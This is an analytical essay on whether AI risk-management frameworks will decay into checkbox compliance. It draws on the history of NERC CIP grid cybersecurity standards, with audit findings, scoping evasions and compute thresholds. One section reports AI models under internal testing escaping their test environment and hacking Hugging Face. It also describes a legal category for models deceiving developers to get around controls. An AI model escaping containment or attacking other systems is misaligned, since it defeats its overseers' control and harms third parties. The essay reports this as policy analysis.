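# Whether AI risk management frameworks will decay into checkbox compliance

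## What checkbox compliance is, and the two sets of rules compared

An AI risk management framework is a structured set of steps for finding, measuring, reducing and documenting the risks of AI systems. Governments have written some of these frameworks as voluntary guidance and others as law, and AI companies have written their own. All of them rely partly on records. A company does something about a risk, records what it did, and shows the record to someone who did not see the work. People who work under older safety rules often complain of "checkbox compliance", by which they mean that keeping records takes the place of reducing risks. Such complaints have a long history in the North American electricity grid. Since 2008, the companies that run its high-voltage network have had to follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) cybersecurity standards, which are enforced by the North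 American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and known as NERC CIP. AI frameworks are much younger, and few have been through a full round of audits and penalties, so the grid offers some idea of what may happen to them.

For the doctoral thesis *The Effect of North American Electric Reliability Corporation Critical Infrastructure Protection Standards*, Ladendorff (2014) interviewed specialists who had put these standards into practice. One described an exercise that a utility's compliance department had cancelled. Utilities run exercises to test their equipment, their emergency response and their ability to recover from a cyberattack. The department feared that this one might uncover a weakness, which the company might have to report and NERC might punish with a fine. The specialist objected that nobody can fix weaknesses without permission to look for them, but the department still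 refused. This is one anonymous participant's account, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen.

### A definition and a test

Checkbox compliance means meeting the letter of a requirement to satisfy the checker while doing little to reduce the risk that prompted it. One sign of it is that the record would look the same if the risk had not fallen.

Under a rule that requires utilities to review software patches every 35 days, two utilities might each file about ten signed reviews a year. An engineer at one compares every patch with the equipment on site, while someone at the other just opens the list and writes "reviewed". Their files look the same, so the files are poor evidence that anyone is safer. If a utility hires a team to break into its control centre, a report that the team failed is much harder to produce when the defences are bad. It is still possible, for instance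 if the utility tells the team to stay away from the weakest systems, so the difference between the two kinds of evidence is one of degree.

The cancelled exercise does badly on it. The utility's files recorded no weaknesses from that exercise, and would have recorded none whether its defences were excellent or poor. Nobody had to lie, and the compliance staff may well have thought they were protecting the company.

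Some utilities openly broke the rules, which is a different problem from checkbox compliance because the checker is not satisfied. Another of Ladendorff's participants described accountants who compared the millions that compliance would cost with a likely fine of about $10,000 and concluded that paying the fine made more sense. The obvious remedy for this is a larger fine, but that might make checkbox compliance worse, since fear of a fine stopped the exercise.

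A company can also follow a bad rule in good faith. Joe Weiss, a control-systems specialist and persistent critic of the standards, gave an example in Control Global's *The NERC CIP's are not making the grid more secure or reliable* (2015). He wrote that the standards require periodic password changes on protective relays, the devices that trip a circuit breaker when they sense a fault. To manage this, he argued, a utility with hundreds or thousands of substations would most likely connect the relays to an outside network, giving attackers a new route in. Weiss did not say how many utilities had done this, but if he was right, those that did became more exposed to attack while complying as the rule-writers intended.

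The test alone does not separate this case from checkbox compliance, because a log of password changes looks the same whether the risk rose or fell. We also have to ask whether the company could have met the same rule in a way that reduced the risk. It could have with the patch reviews, so better checking might help there. With the relays, on Weiss's account, a large utility could hardly have done so, and someone has to rewrite the rule.

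A minimum standard can be useful even though critics sometimes dismiss it as box-ticking because it is dull. A utility that installs patches only because an auditor will ask about them has still installed them. Sahin, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, summarised earlier evaluations of NERC CIP, which found that the standards gave the grid baseline security and that organisations tended to treat them as a "check-the-box" exercise. Participants in Ladendorff's interviews generally thought the standards had made the grid more reliable, but a prominent theme was that companies cared more about compliance than about securing their equipment. These are opinions, not measurements, but they are compatible, because the same rule can improve security at a careless utility and waste a careful one's time.

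### Why records drift away from results

Economists usually explain the drift with Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The same reasoning applies to compliance records. Before anyone audits patch logs, mostly the people who take patching seriously keep them, so a good log is a fair sign of good patching. Once an auditor grades the log, every utility has a reason to produce one, and the easiest way is to write the log without doing the patching. How far a record degrades as a sign depends on how much easier it is to produce than the result it is supposed to show. Where a company can hardly get the record without the result, the record degrades little.

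Sociologists have a different explanation, which doesn't require anyone to be chasing a score. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures, such as departments, plans and policies, largely because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. Real work seldom fits these structures well, so organisations let what they do differ from what the structures prescribe, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They also avoid close inspection that would expose the gap. A compliance department that prefers not to run a security exercise fits this description rather well.

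Lauren Edelman applied the idea to law. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do, employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman found that courts came to treat the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In effect, the companies had helped decide what the law required of them. Her argument is the one in this literature that bears most directly on AI, because several new laws require companies to write their own safety documents and leave much of the content open.

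Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) argues that auditors can rarely inspect the work itself, such as a hospital's care or a bank's lending, so they inspect the organisation's own system for controlling it. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit, which is a different skill from doing the work well.

None of this makes decay inevitable, because rules that exist only on paper can start to affect practice if someone with authority insists on them. In a 2010 study of an American primary school, Tim Hallett followed a new principal who enforced accountability rules that teachers had long ignored. Enforcing the rules changed what happened in classrooms and caused the teachers considerable distress.

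### How NERC CIP works

The power industry set up NERC as a voluntary body after a 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States. In August 2003 a much larger blackout hit the Northeast and parts of Canada, affecting 50 million people and costing more than six billion dollars, according to figures Ladendorff collected. It discredited the idea that the industry could look after reliability on its own, though it was not caused by a cyberattack. Also in August 2003, NERC approved its first comprehensive cybersecurity standard, which was voluntary and had utilities certify their own compliance.

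Congress then passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005. According to NERC's (2016) filing to Nova Scotia's regulator, the law tasked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) with certifying one organisation to develop binding standards, and FERC chose NERC in 2006. Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?* dates the first mandatory reliability standards, which covered operating and planning the grid, to June 2007. The CIP standards became mandatory in 2008, and Ladendorff dates full compliance to July 2010. The grid went from self-certification to enforceable rules in about five years, a period that included both a disaster and the 2005 law.

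Industry drafting teams write each standard, and NERC proposes it to FERC. FERC can approve the standard, and can also order NERC to write a new one or revise an existing one. Sahin and colleagues describe the process as consensus-driven and warn that it may bring small changes when a new threat calls for quick ones. There are now 14 standards, numbered CIP-002 to CIP-015. For example, CIP-004 covers staff training, CIP-007 covers patches, antivirus protection and logging, and CIP-013 covers risks from suppliers.

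Each utility then rates the impact of each of its computer systems as high, medium or low, which determines how many requirements apply to that system. The utility carries out the requirements and keeps evidence that it has done so. Regional entities, to which NERC delegates most auditing and enforcement, examine that evidence every few years. Utilities also report their own violations when they find them. Penalties could reach a million dollars a day for each violation, according to Ladendorff. Tim Conway, writing for the security-training company SANS, says that NERC develops standards, audits compliance and enforces penalties, and that it also runs the industry's centre for sharing information about threats, which means utilities get warnings about attacks from the same organisation that can fine them.

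Most of what passes along this chain is documents. FERC reads a standard, auditors read evidence, and enforcement staff read the auditors' findings. Another of Ladendorff's participants complained that "we are not demonstrating security, we are documenting security."

### The AI instruments in December 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) divides the work into four functions: setting policies and responsibilities across the organisation ("govern"), identifying a system's context and possible harms ("map"), testing for and tracking those harms ("measure"), and deciding what to do about them ("manage"). NIST added a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024. It is now revising the framework, partly because the White House told it, in the AI Action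 Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. NIST also plans a profile for operators of critical infrastructure, including the power companies already under NERC CIP, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page as of April 2026.

No agency enforces the NIST framework and no one certifies compliance with it, but it can still gain legal weight. Dhiman's *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that Colorado's first AI law let companies cite the framework in their defence. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. Recent US documents may also mention the framework alongside the term "super intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that a White House order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence", while leaving legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's topic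 page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated the day after the order, still lists the framework under its old name, the AI Risk Management Framework.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard, published in December 2023, for what it calls an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs its use of AI. Unlike the NIST framework, it offers a certificate. An accredited body audits the organisation against the standard, which includes an annex of 38 controls. The certificate typically lasts three years, with a lighter audit each year. Dhiman stresses that the certificate covers the organisation's processes and does not establish that any particular AI system is safe or lawful. A customer who sees it on a supplier's website could easily mistake it for proof that the supplier's AI systems are safe or lawful.

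The EU AI Act is a binding law that entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, puts light transparency duties on others, and places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Providers of these systems must run a risk-management process, keep technical documentation and logs, provide for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and security. A May 2026 deal postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Duties on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025, with extra ones for the most powerful models. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

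Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the technical expertise, and it gives public bodies the means to check. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency on the ground that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a fair point about prescriptive rules, but it doesn't establish how effective the checks will be, and the employers Edelman studied give us reason to question that.

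New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers of such models with revenues above $500 million must register with the state and publish a safety framework. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it starts to apply in 2027. It adds a yearly independent third-party audit of developers' safety practices, according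 to Edinger's *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026).

These state laws centre on frontier safety frameworks, which began as voluntary promises. In a framework, an AI company states which dangerous capabilities it will test for, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and noted that most such risk management was still voluntary. Companies can and do rewrite their frameworks. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the current version of their own framework, but they still choose most of its content. Companies also continue to make promises outside the law. In September 2026, technology executives signed a voluntary framework for self-regulation at the White House (Leong,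 *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, 2026).

### Three kinds of rule

What a company has to do to follow a rule matters at least as much for checkbox compliance as whether the rule is voluntary or mandatory, since companies also tick boxes to please customers and insurers. In a 2003 article on regulation, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer sorted rules by which stage of a company's work they regulate, and their scheme fits both the grid and AI.

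A prescriptive rule applies to the action itself and specifies what a company must do, such as reviewing patches every 35 days. It is easy to audit, but a company can often produce the record with little effort and without achieving the result. An outcome-based rule specifies the result, such as keeping intruders out of the control centre, and leaves the method to the company. This ties the record to the result, provided that someone can measure it. That is hard for rare disasters, because a utility with no intrusions may be secure or may just not have been attacked. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires a company to write and follow its own plan for managing a risk. It suits fast-changing technology, but a company can comply fully by following a plan that commits it to very little.

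NERC CIP is largely prescriptive, although some parts, such as the supplier-risk standard CIP-013, require plans. The AI instruments consist mostly of management-based rules. Evidence about patch logs from the grid therefore has to be applied to AI with care, and the parts of CIP that require plans will often be more useful comparisons. The sorting below involves some judgement. For instance, Dhiman calls the NIST framework outcome-based, but many of its outcomes describe the organisation, such as having clear and documented responsibilities.

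| Instrument | Voluntary or mandatory, December 2026 | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP | Mandatory since 2008 | Mostly prescriptive, with some outcome-based and management-based parts |
| NIST AI RMF | Voluntary | Outcome-based in form, largely management-based in content |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Management-based |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mandatory from December 2027 or August 2028 | Management-based, with outcome-based duties on accuracy and security and prescriptive ones on documents and logs |
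| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI models | Mandatory since August 2025 | Prescriptive on documentation; management-based for the most powerful models |
| SB 53 (California) | Mandatory since January 2026 | Management-based |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Mandatory from 1 January 2027 | Management-based |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Mandatory from 2027 | Management-based, with a yearly outside audit |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Voluntary, except where a law such as SB 53 requires them | Management-based |

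## Deciding which systems the rules cover

Each rule in the table above applies only to some systems, and the easiest way to deal with a rule is to stay outside it. If a utility classifies a computer as outside the patch-review rule, it no longer has to do the reviews, keep signed records or answer the auditor's questions. Classifying the computer this way takes a single decision, often an arguable one, so nobody has to lie. Faking the reviews would take a false record every month, and an auditor might catch any of them.

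Mistakes about scope are also hard to find. Auditors commonly draw a sample from the company's own list of covered systems and check the evidence for those, so they can't pick a system that is missing from the list. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) describes identifying and categorising systems as the foundation of the standards, because a utility that rates a system too low may never apply the controls that the risk calls for. This isn't strictly checkbox compliance, since a system outside the rule has no requirement to meet, but the effect is much the same for anyone who relies on the company's clean audit.

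### When utilities chose their own critical assets

The first version of CIP-002, the standard that sets the scope of the CIP rules, left most of that decision to the utilities. Each utility used its own "risk-based" method to identify its critical assets, the power plants, substations and control centres whose failure would harm the grid's reliability. It then listed the computers essential to running those assets, called critical cyber assets. Nearly all the other CIP requirements applied only to the listed computers, so a utility that found no critical assets had few other requirements to meet.

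Many utilities identified no critical assets. *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), a letter to the industry from NERC's chief security officer, reported the results of a survey covering the second half of 2008. Only 31% of the companies that answered had named a critical asset, and 23% had named a critical cyber asset. Among companies that owned or operated power plants, 29% had named a critical asset. Just under 63% of the owners of transmission lines and substations had done so, which means more than a third had declared that nothing they owned was critical.

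These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Assante expected many small companies to have nothing critical. In the *2009 FERC Cybersecurity Letter* to a congressional subcommittee, FERC's chairman, Wellinghoff (2009), pointed out that the survey gave a small company the same weight as one with many generating units. The survey therefore didn't show how much of the country's generating capacity the 29% owned. The result would be unremarkable if they owned nearly all of it, but alarming if they owned half. Wellinghoff still considered the gap serious.

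Some of the empty lists probably came from engineers applying sound reasoning about equipment failure to cyberattacks. Engineers design the grid to survive the loss of its largest single component, so they could often conclude in good faith that customers would hardly notice if one substation failed. Assante argued that this reasoning doesn't hold for cyberattacks. An attacker can strike many substations at once, and can also operate the equipment maliciously, which may do more damage than switching it off.

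He also suspected that utilities had started with an empty list and added an asset only when their method forced them to, which he called an "add in" approach. He recommended "rule out" instead, in which a utility treats every asset as critical until it can show otherwise. The two approaches differ only on doubtful cases and forgotten equipment, which "add in" leaves outside the rules and "rule out" keeps inside until someone gives a reason to remove them.

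According to Wellinghoff's letter, when FERC approved the standards in January 2008, it had already found that they gave utilities significant discretion over what to protect, and it directed NERC to add an outside review of the utilities' lists. Fifteen months later, NERC was still drafting that change.

### Taking the equipment out

A utility could also shrink its list by changing its equipment. Under the early versions of CIP-002, a computer generally counted as a critical cyber asset only if it used a routable protocol or accepted dial-up connections. Routable protocols, which office networks and the internet use, give each message an address so that it can pass from one network to another. A computer connected only by older serial lines, which join one device directly to another, generally did not count.

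In Joe Weiss's Control Global article, several of the specialists Ladendorff interviewed describe what followed. One said that organisations had paid to "rip out fiber and CAT-5", the cables of a modern network, and install serial cable because they calculated that this would cost less than complying. Another had seen more than a few utilities convert their remote-access connections back to serial. A third said, "Every entity I know plays the game that way."

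At least five of Ladendorff's 13 interviewees (a count based on the job titles listed) described something like this, so the practice was clearly familiar to this group. We can't tell from the interviews how many utilities did it, because several of the 13 were consultants who had worked for more than one company, and two of them may have been describing the same one.

The change may not have made the grid less safe. A remote attacker has more trouble reaching a serial line than a networked one, which is a decent reason to treat the two differently. Weiss objected that serial connections often run through converters that put them back on a network. He added that utilities were installing the same kinds of networked devices in "smart grid" projects on local distribution lines, which the standards do not cover. The effect on security therefore varied from site to site, but in every case the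 utility no longer had to show an auditor anything about that equipment.

### Fixed numbers replace judgement

In Version 4 of the standards, NERC eventually stopped letting utilities choose their own method and gave them numerical criteria, known in the industry as "bright lines". The ISO/RTO Council (2011), an association of regional grid operators, noted in its comments on the proposal that the criteria were meant to be uniform, and that FERC regarded Version 4 as an "interim step" towards what it had ordered in 2008. FERC approved Version 4 in 2012 but replaced it with Version 5 before it took effect. Utilities had to follow Version 5 from July 2016, eight years after the standards became mandatory.

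Version 5 introduced the high, medium and low ratings. Some of its main criteria are as follows.

| What the computer system serves | Rating |
|---|---|
| Control centre of a reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area | High |
| Control centre that balances supply and demand for 3,000 MW of generation or more | High |
| Control centre that operates 1,500 MW of generation or more in one interconnection | Medium |
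| Single power plant of 1,500 MW or more, if the system could affect that much output within 15 minutes | Medium |
| Transmission equipment at 500 kilovolts or above | Medium |
| Most other equipment on the high-voltage network | Low |

An interconnection is a large separate grid, such as the Texas grid, whose generators all run in step. The drafters based the 1,500 MW figure on the reserves that grid operators keep ready in case a large plant suddenly fails. A loss much bigger than those reserves could force operators to cut off customers, so the figure has some physical basis. However, 1,500 MW is a far larger share of the Texas grid than of the eastern one.

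The last row of the table gives a low rating to equipment that meets no higher criterion. The first version would have left that equipment out altogether, so the change comes close to Assante's "rule out" approach. The definitions, as quoted in FERC's 2025 report, also require a utility to disregard redundancy when it judges what harm a compromised computer could do. An engineer therefore cannot leave a substation off the list, even in good faith, because another one would take over. However, low-impact systems are subject to far fewer requirements than the others, so utilities now have a reason to aim for a low rating.

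An owner can get a low rating by redesigning a plant. Suppose that four generating units of 500 MW each share a control system. That system can affect 2,000 MW and rates medium. If the owner gives each unit its own system, none of them can affect more than 500 MW, and all four rate low. Unlike a change of label, this reduces the risk, because an intruder in one system can now shut down only a quarter of the plant. But an attacker who breaks into all four can still shut down all 2,000 MW, and has to get past only the controls required for low-impact systems.

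Widening the scope can also do harm, since a regulator that covers every system may get more documentation but have fewer plants available in an emergency. According to Weiss, the New England grid operator warned during the work on Version 5 that specific controls for low-impact assets might lead owners to withdraw their "black start" units, which restart the grid after a total blackout. Small utilities have also opposed putting low-impact systems under new standards, mainly because of cost.

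### What the audits still found

Once the criteria were in place, disputes about scope shifted to what a utility should count and when. FERC's *2024 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2024) advised utilities to rate control centres at a single site as one if only their computer networks were separate. The next year's audits found generation that companies had left out of their totals. According to the 2025 report, some utilities run hundreds of small generators connected to local lines, many of them below 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of capacity close to megawatts). The utilities did not count the small ones because a single generator normally has to exceed 20 MVA to belong to the regulated grid. In some cases a company was operating more than 500 of them, with a combined capacity above 1,700 MVA, which exceeded the 1,500 MW threshold for a control centre.

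FERC published its 2026 audit findings on 13 October. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an analysis by a consultancy that advises utilities, reports that two of the three lessons again concerned scope. One was that new solar, wind and battery plants were selling power before anyone had rated their computer systems, and in some cases before the owner had registered with NERC. Such a plant generally comes under the rules once it passes 75 MVA. Developers often build in phases, and several told the auditors they had planned to wait until the final phase to consider registering. A 300 MVA solar farm built in three equal phases would exceed 75 MVA with the first. One company ran above the threshold for more than a year before it registered.

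The other lesson concerned shared control centres. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* describes two arrangements in which an unregistered parent company or a contractor ran several registered operators' power plants from one control centre. Each operator rated its own systems low, and none had a process that took account of the combined total.

Five operators in the same interconnection, each with 400 MW of wind and solar power, could hire one contractor to run all their plants from one room. Each operator would compare its 400 MW with the 1,500 MW threshold and conclude that its systems are low-impact. But the contractor controls 2,000 MW from that room, so the room's systems should rate medium and meet a much longer set of requirements. Someone who broke into them could shut down all 2,000 MW at once, which may be more than the grid has in reserve.

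Each operator's arithmetic is right for its own plants, but CIP-002 applies the threshold to the control centre, whoever owns the plants. With three operators, the room would control 1,200 MW and a low rating would be correct. The fourth brings the total to 1,600 MW, so the correct rating for the first three changes when the contractor signs a contract they may never hear about. An unregistered contractor has no duty under the standards to tell them or to calculate the total itself. NERC's oversight plan for 2027 lists the aggregation of control among its security risks, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*.

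It is hard to say how common these problems are. FERC's staff audit only several companies a year and publish the results without names, and in 2026 they again found that most of what they examined met the requirements. They attributed the late registrations to misunderstanding or ignorance of the rule, which may well be right. But if companies were merely confused, some should rate their systems too high, and none of the reported mistakes are of that kind, though auditors have little reason to report them.

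### Compute and revenue thresholds for AI

Laws on frontier AI have used numerical thresholds from the start. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places heavier duties, including publishing a framework, on those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures. The EU AI Act has no revenue test for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure.

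By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, in its training data. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens of training data. Six times 4.05 × 10¹¹ times 1.56 × 10¹³ is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold and well under half of California's. European and Californian lawmakers could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether this model needed special rules.

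Staying under these thresholds would hurt a company's business. A utility could swap its cables and go on delivering the same electricity, but an AI company that held its training below 10²⁶ operations would usually end up with a weaker product than its competitors. California's lawmakers also anticipated some of the ways a company might divide up its training or revenue to avoid the rules. The compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't get under the threshold by training in stages, and the revenue test includes the developer's affiliates. Counting affiliates would cover a case like that of the parent company in FERC's audits, but not one like the contractor's.

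The larger difficulty is that compute and revenue are stand-ins for danger, and their relation to it changes. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations in a little over two years, without any attempt to game the rules. A 1,500 MW threshold for control centres stays meaningful much longer, because a megawatt is the same amount of power every year. Revenue is also an imperfect measure, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet on sale could train a very powerful model and escape the duty to publish a framework, although SB 53 would still place some lighter duties on it.

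### Systems whose owners judge themselves

Rules for everyday uses of AI depend more on judgement, and they closely resemble the first CIP-002. Article 6 of the EU AI Act lets the provider of a system in one of the Act's high-risk areas, such as hiring or education, conclude that its own system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider can rely on any of four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves on something a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

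A tool that converts job applications into a standard format plausibly performs a narrow procedural task. If the supplier adds a feature that ranks the applicants, the tool is evaluating people, but the supplier may still be tempted to call it preparatory because a recruiter makes the final choice. The Act rules this out in most such cases because a system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk. Many other tools are harder to classify. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the appliedAI Institute in Germany assessed 106 business AI systems against the draft law. It judged 18% of them to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not decide about the other 40%.

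The Act does give authorities more tools than FERC had in 2008. A provider that claims the exception must document its reasons before putting the system on the market and give them to a national authority on request. The Act as passed in 2024 also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify a system, and can fine a provider that misclassified one to avoid the rules. How much they will use these powers is unknown, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

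New York City has already tried something similar with fewer safeguards. Under its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias by sex and race within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit and notify the candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that describes the score as one factor among several can decide that the law does not apply without filing any record of that decision.

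In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required postings. Eighteen employers (under 5%) had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Nobody can calculate a rate of law-breaking from these figures, because an employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may use one that it considers outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. The study's title refers to the fact that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart.

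The city's enforcement did little to establish which employers the law covered. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller's office, found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about automated employment decision tools in two years. The department had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 possible cases. Some of the difference may arise because the auditors counted possible cases, but a gap that size suggests that the department was treating employers' silence as a sign that the law didn't cover them.

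Assante could follow up on his 31% figure because NERC had a register of the companies it regulated and could require each of them to say whether it had any critical assets. The answers may have been wrong, but someone had signed them, and NERC could ask the companies that had reported none to explain why, as Assante's letter said it would. New York City has no list of the employers that use hiring tools, so it doesn't know which employers to ask.

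### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. The Hugging Face incident triggered none of the disclosure rules in SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law, although many people would expect such a law to cover an AI system that breaks out and attacks another company. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state's position was that the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting.

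OpenAI plainly meets the compute and revenue tests for a large frontier developer. The gap was in which events SB 53 counts as a "critical safety incident". The law defines four kinds. Three involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe that has actually happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injures nobody can easily fit none of the four.

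OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. Constantin calls it the first major AI laboratory to request changes to the law. OpenAI's proposed definition is narrow, centring on conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face hack largely fits that definition. If a model escaped and deleted a company's public files without touching anything confidential, the incident might not count. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the mistake came earlier, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, and signed SB 53 instead.

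Fixed criteria end one kind of evasion. A utility can no longer say that it considered a 2,000 MW control centre unimportant. It can still miscalculate the total capacity, but anyone with a list of the plants can recalculate it. There is no similar way to check an employer's claim that its hiring software is only one factor among several, so Article 6 and Local Law 144 seem more exposed to wishful classification than the compute thresholds do. Fixed criteria still need someone to check them, and FERC's auditors found the shared control rooms years after the threshold was in place, and only at the few companies they visited.

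Criteria also reflect only what the rule-writers thought to count, and cases later arise that they did not foresee. Regulators handle this better when someone outside the company can add a system that the threshold leaves out. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities or number of users, and the provider of a model above that threshold can try to persuade the Commission that it should not be classified that way. California gave no agency the power to add models. From 2027, its Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer every year, but it can only recommend changes, and only the legislature can make them.

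## Proving compliance on paper

Once a computer system falls under the rules, its owner must protect it and keep evidence that will convince an auditor, perhaps three years later, that it was protected all along. The auditor sees only this evidence, though keeping it overlaps with the work of protecting the system.

### How a control becomes a document

NERC's *CIP-007-6*, the current standard for patches, passwords and logging, lists requirements in one column of a table and examples of acceptable evidence in the next, headed "Measures". Four rows cover patching. The utility names the sources it watches for new patches, and can show the auditor the list. At least every 35 days, it evaluates what those sources have released and keeps the evaluation. Within another 35 days, it installs each patch that applies or writes a dated plan for dealing with the weakness another way. It must carry out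 the plan on time unless a senior manager or a delegate approves a change to the plan or a later date.

A utility can therefore remain compliant for a long time without installing a patch, provided it keeps its plan up to date. It may have a good reason to wait, since installing a patch can mean taking a generator's controls out of service. But the file looks much the same whether the postponement was careful or lazy, with a plan, a date and an approval.

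Some of the listed evidence is better than that. A utility can scan its equipment to show that it has closed unneeded network connections, and the result changes if somebody opens one. For physical sockets, such as USB ports, it can document that it has fitted a lock or put up a sign. For password strength, the successor standard, NERC's *CIP-007-7*, lists a system-generated report, but also an attestation that refers to the written procedure. The attestation would read the same whether or not anyone had followed the procedure. NERC presents all of these as examples, so a utility may offer stronger evidence, but it has little reason to because stronger evidence is more likely to reveal a violation.

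### What practitioners told Sahin and colleagues

The fullest account of how utilities cope with these demands comes from Sahin and colleagues, who interviewed 22 professionals for about an hour each between May and July 2024. The participants averaged 15 years' experience with the standards. By the study's list of roles, 19 had implemented the standards and eight had worked as auditors, and many had done both. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and personal contacts, and describe the findings as illustrative, not representative. They also warn that the implementers' point of view may dominate, and people who have spent months assembling evidence have reason to call it a waste of time. Still, all 22 said that the standards were important and gave the industry a baseline of security, so they weren't simply opponents of regulation.

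All 22 participants also said that preparing for an audit takes a lot of time. One consultant recalled a company that spent about 2,000 hours just gathering evidence, which is roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. That is a single estimate from memory, and 2,000 hours would matter far more at a small municipal utility than at a large one. Sixteen participants said that some utilities pull people away from operations and maintenance to prepare for audits. Ten thought the effort was not worth the security it produced.

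Nine described mock audits, in which staff rehearse their answers. A consultant who runs them plays a hostile auditor, then an overly friendly one who gets people talking about things they shouldn't mention, then one in between. Michael Power described something close to this when he wrote that organisations learn to make themselves easy to audit. The rehearsals may make the real audit run more smoothly, but they don't make anyone's equipment safer.

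### The arithmetic of zero tolerance

Fourteen of the participants said that the standards allow no errors at all. As one of them put it, "99.9% effectiveness is still non-compliant."

Suppose a utility has 1,000 items to review every 35 days. There are about 10.4 such periods in a year, so its staff carry out about 10,400 checks. If they get 99.9% of them right, they still miss about ten, and each miss can be a violation. Over the three years between audits they would miss about 31. To have even a 50% chance of one clean year, they could afford only about one miss in every 15,000 checks. (This treats the misses as independent. In practice one forgotten supplier may cause a whole batch of them.)

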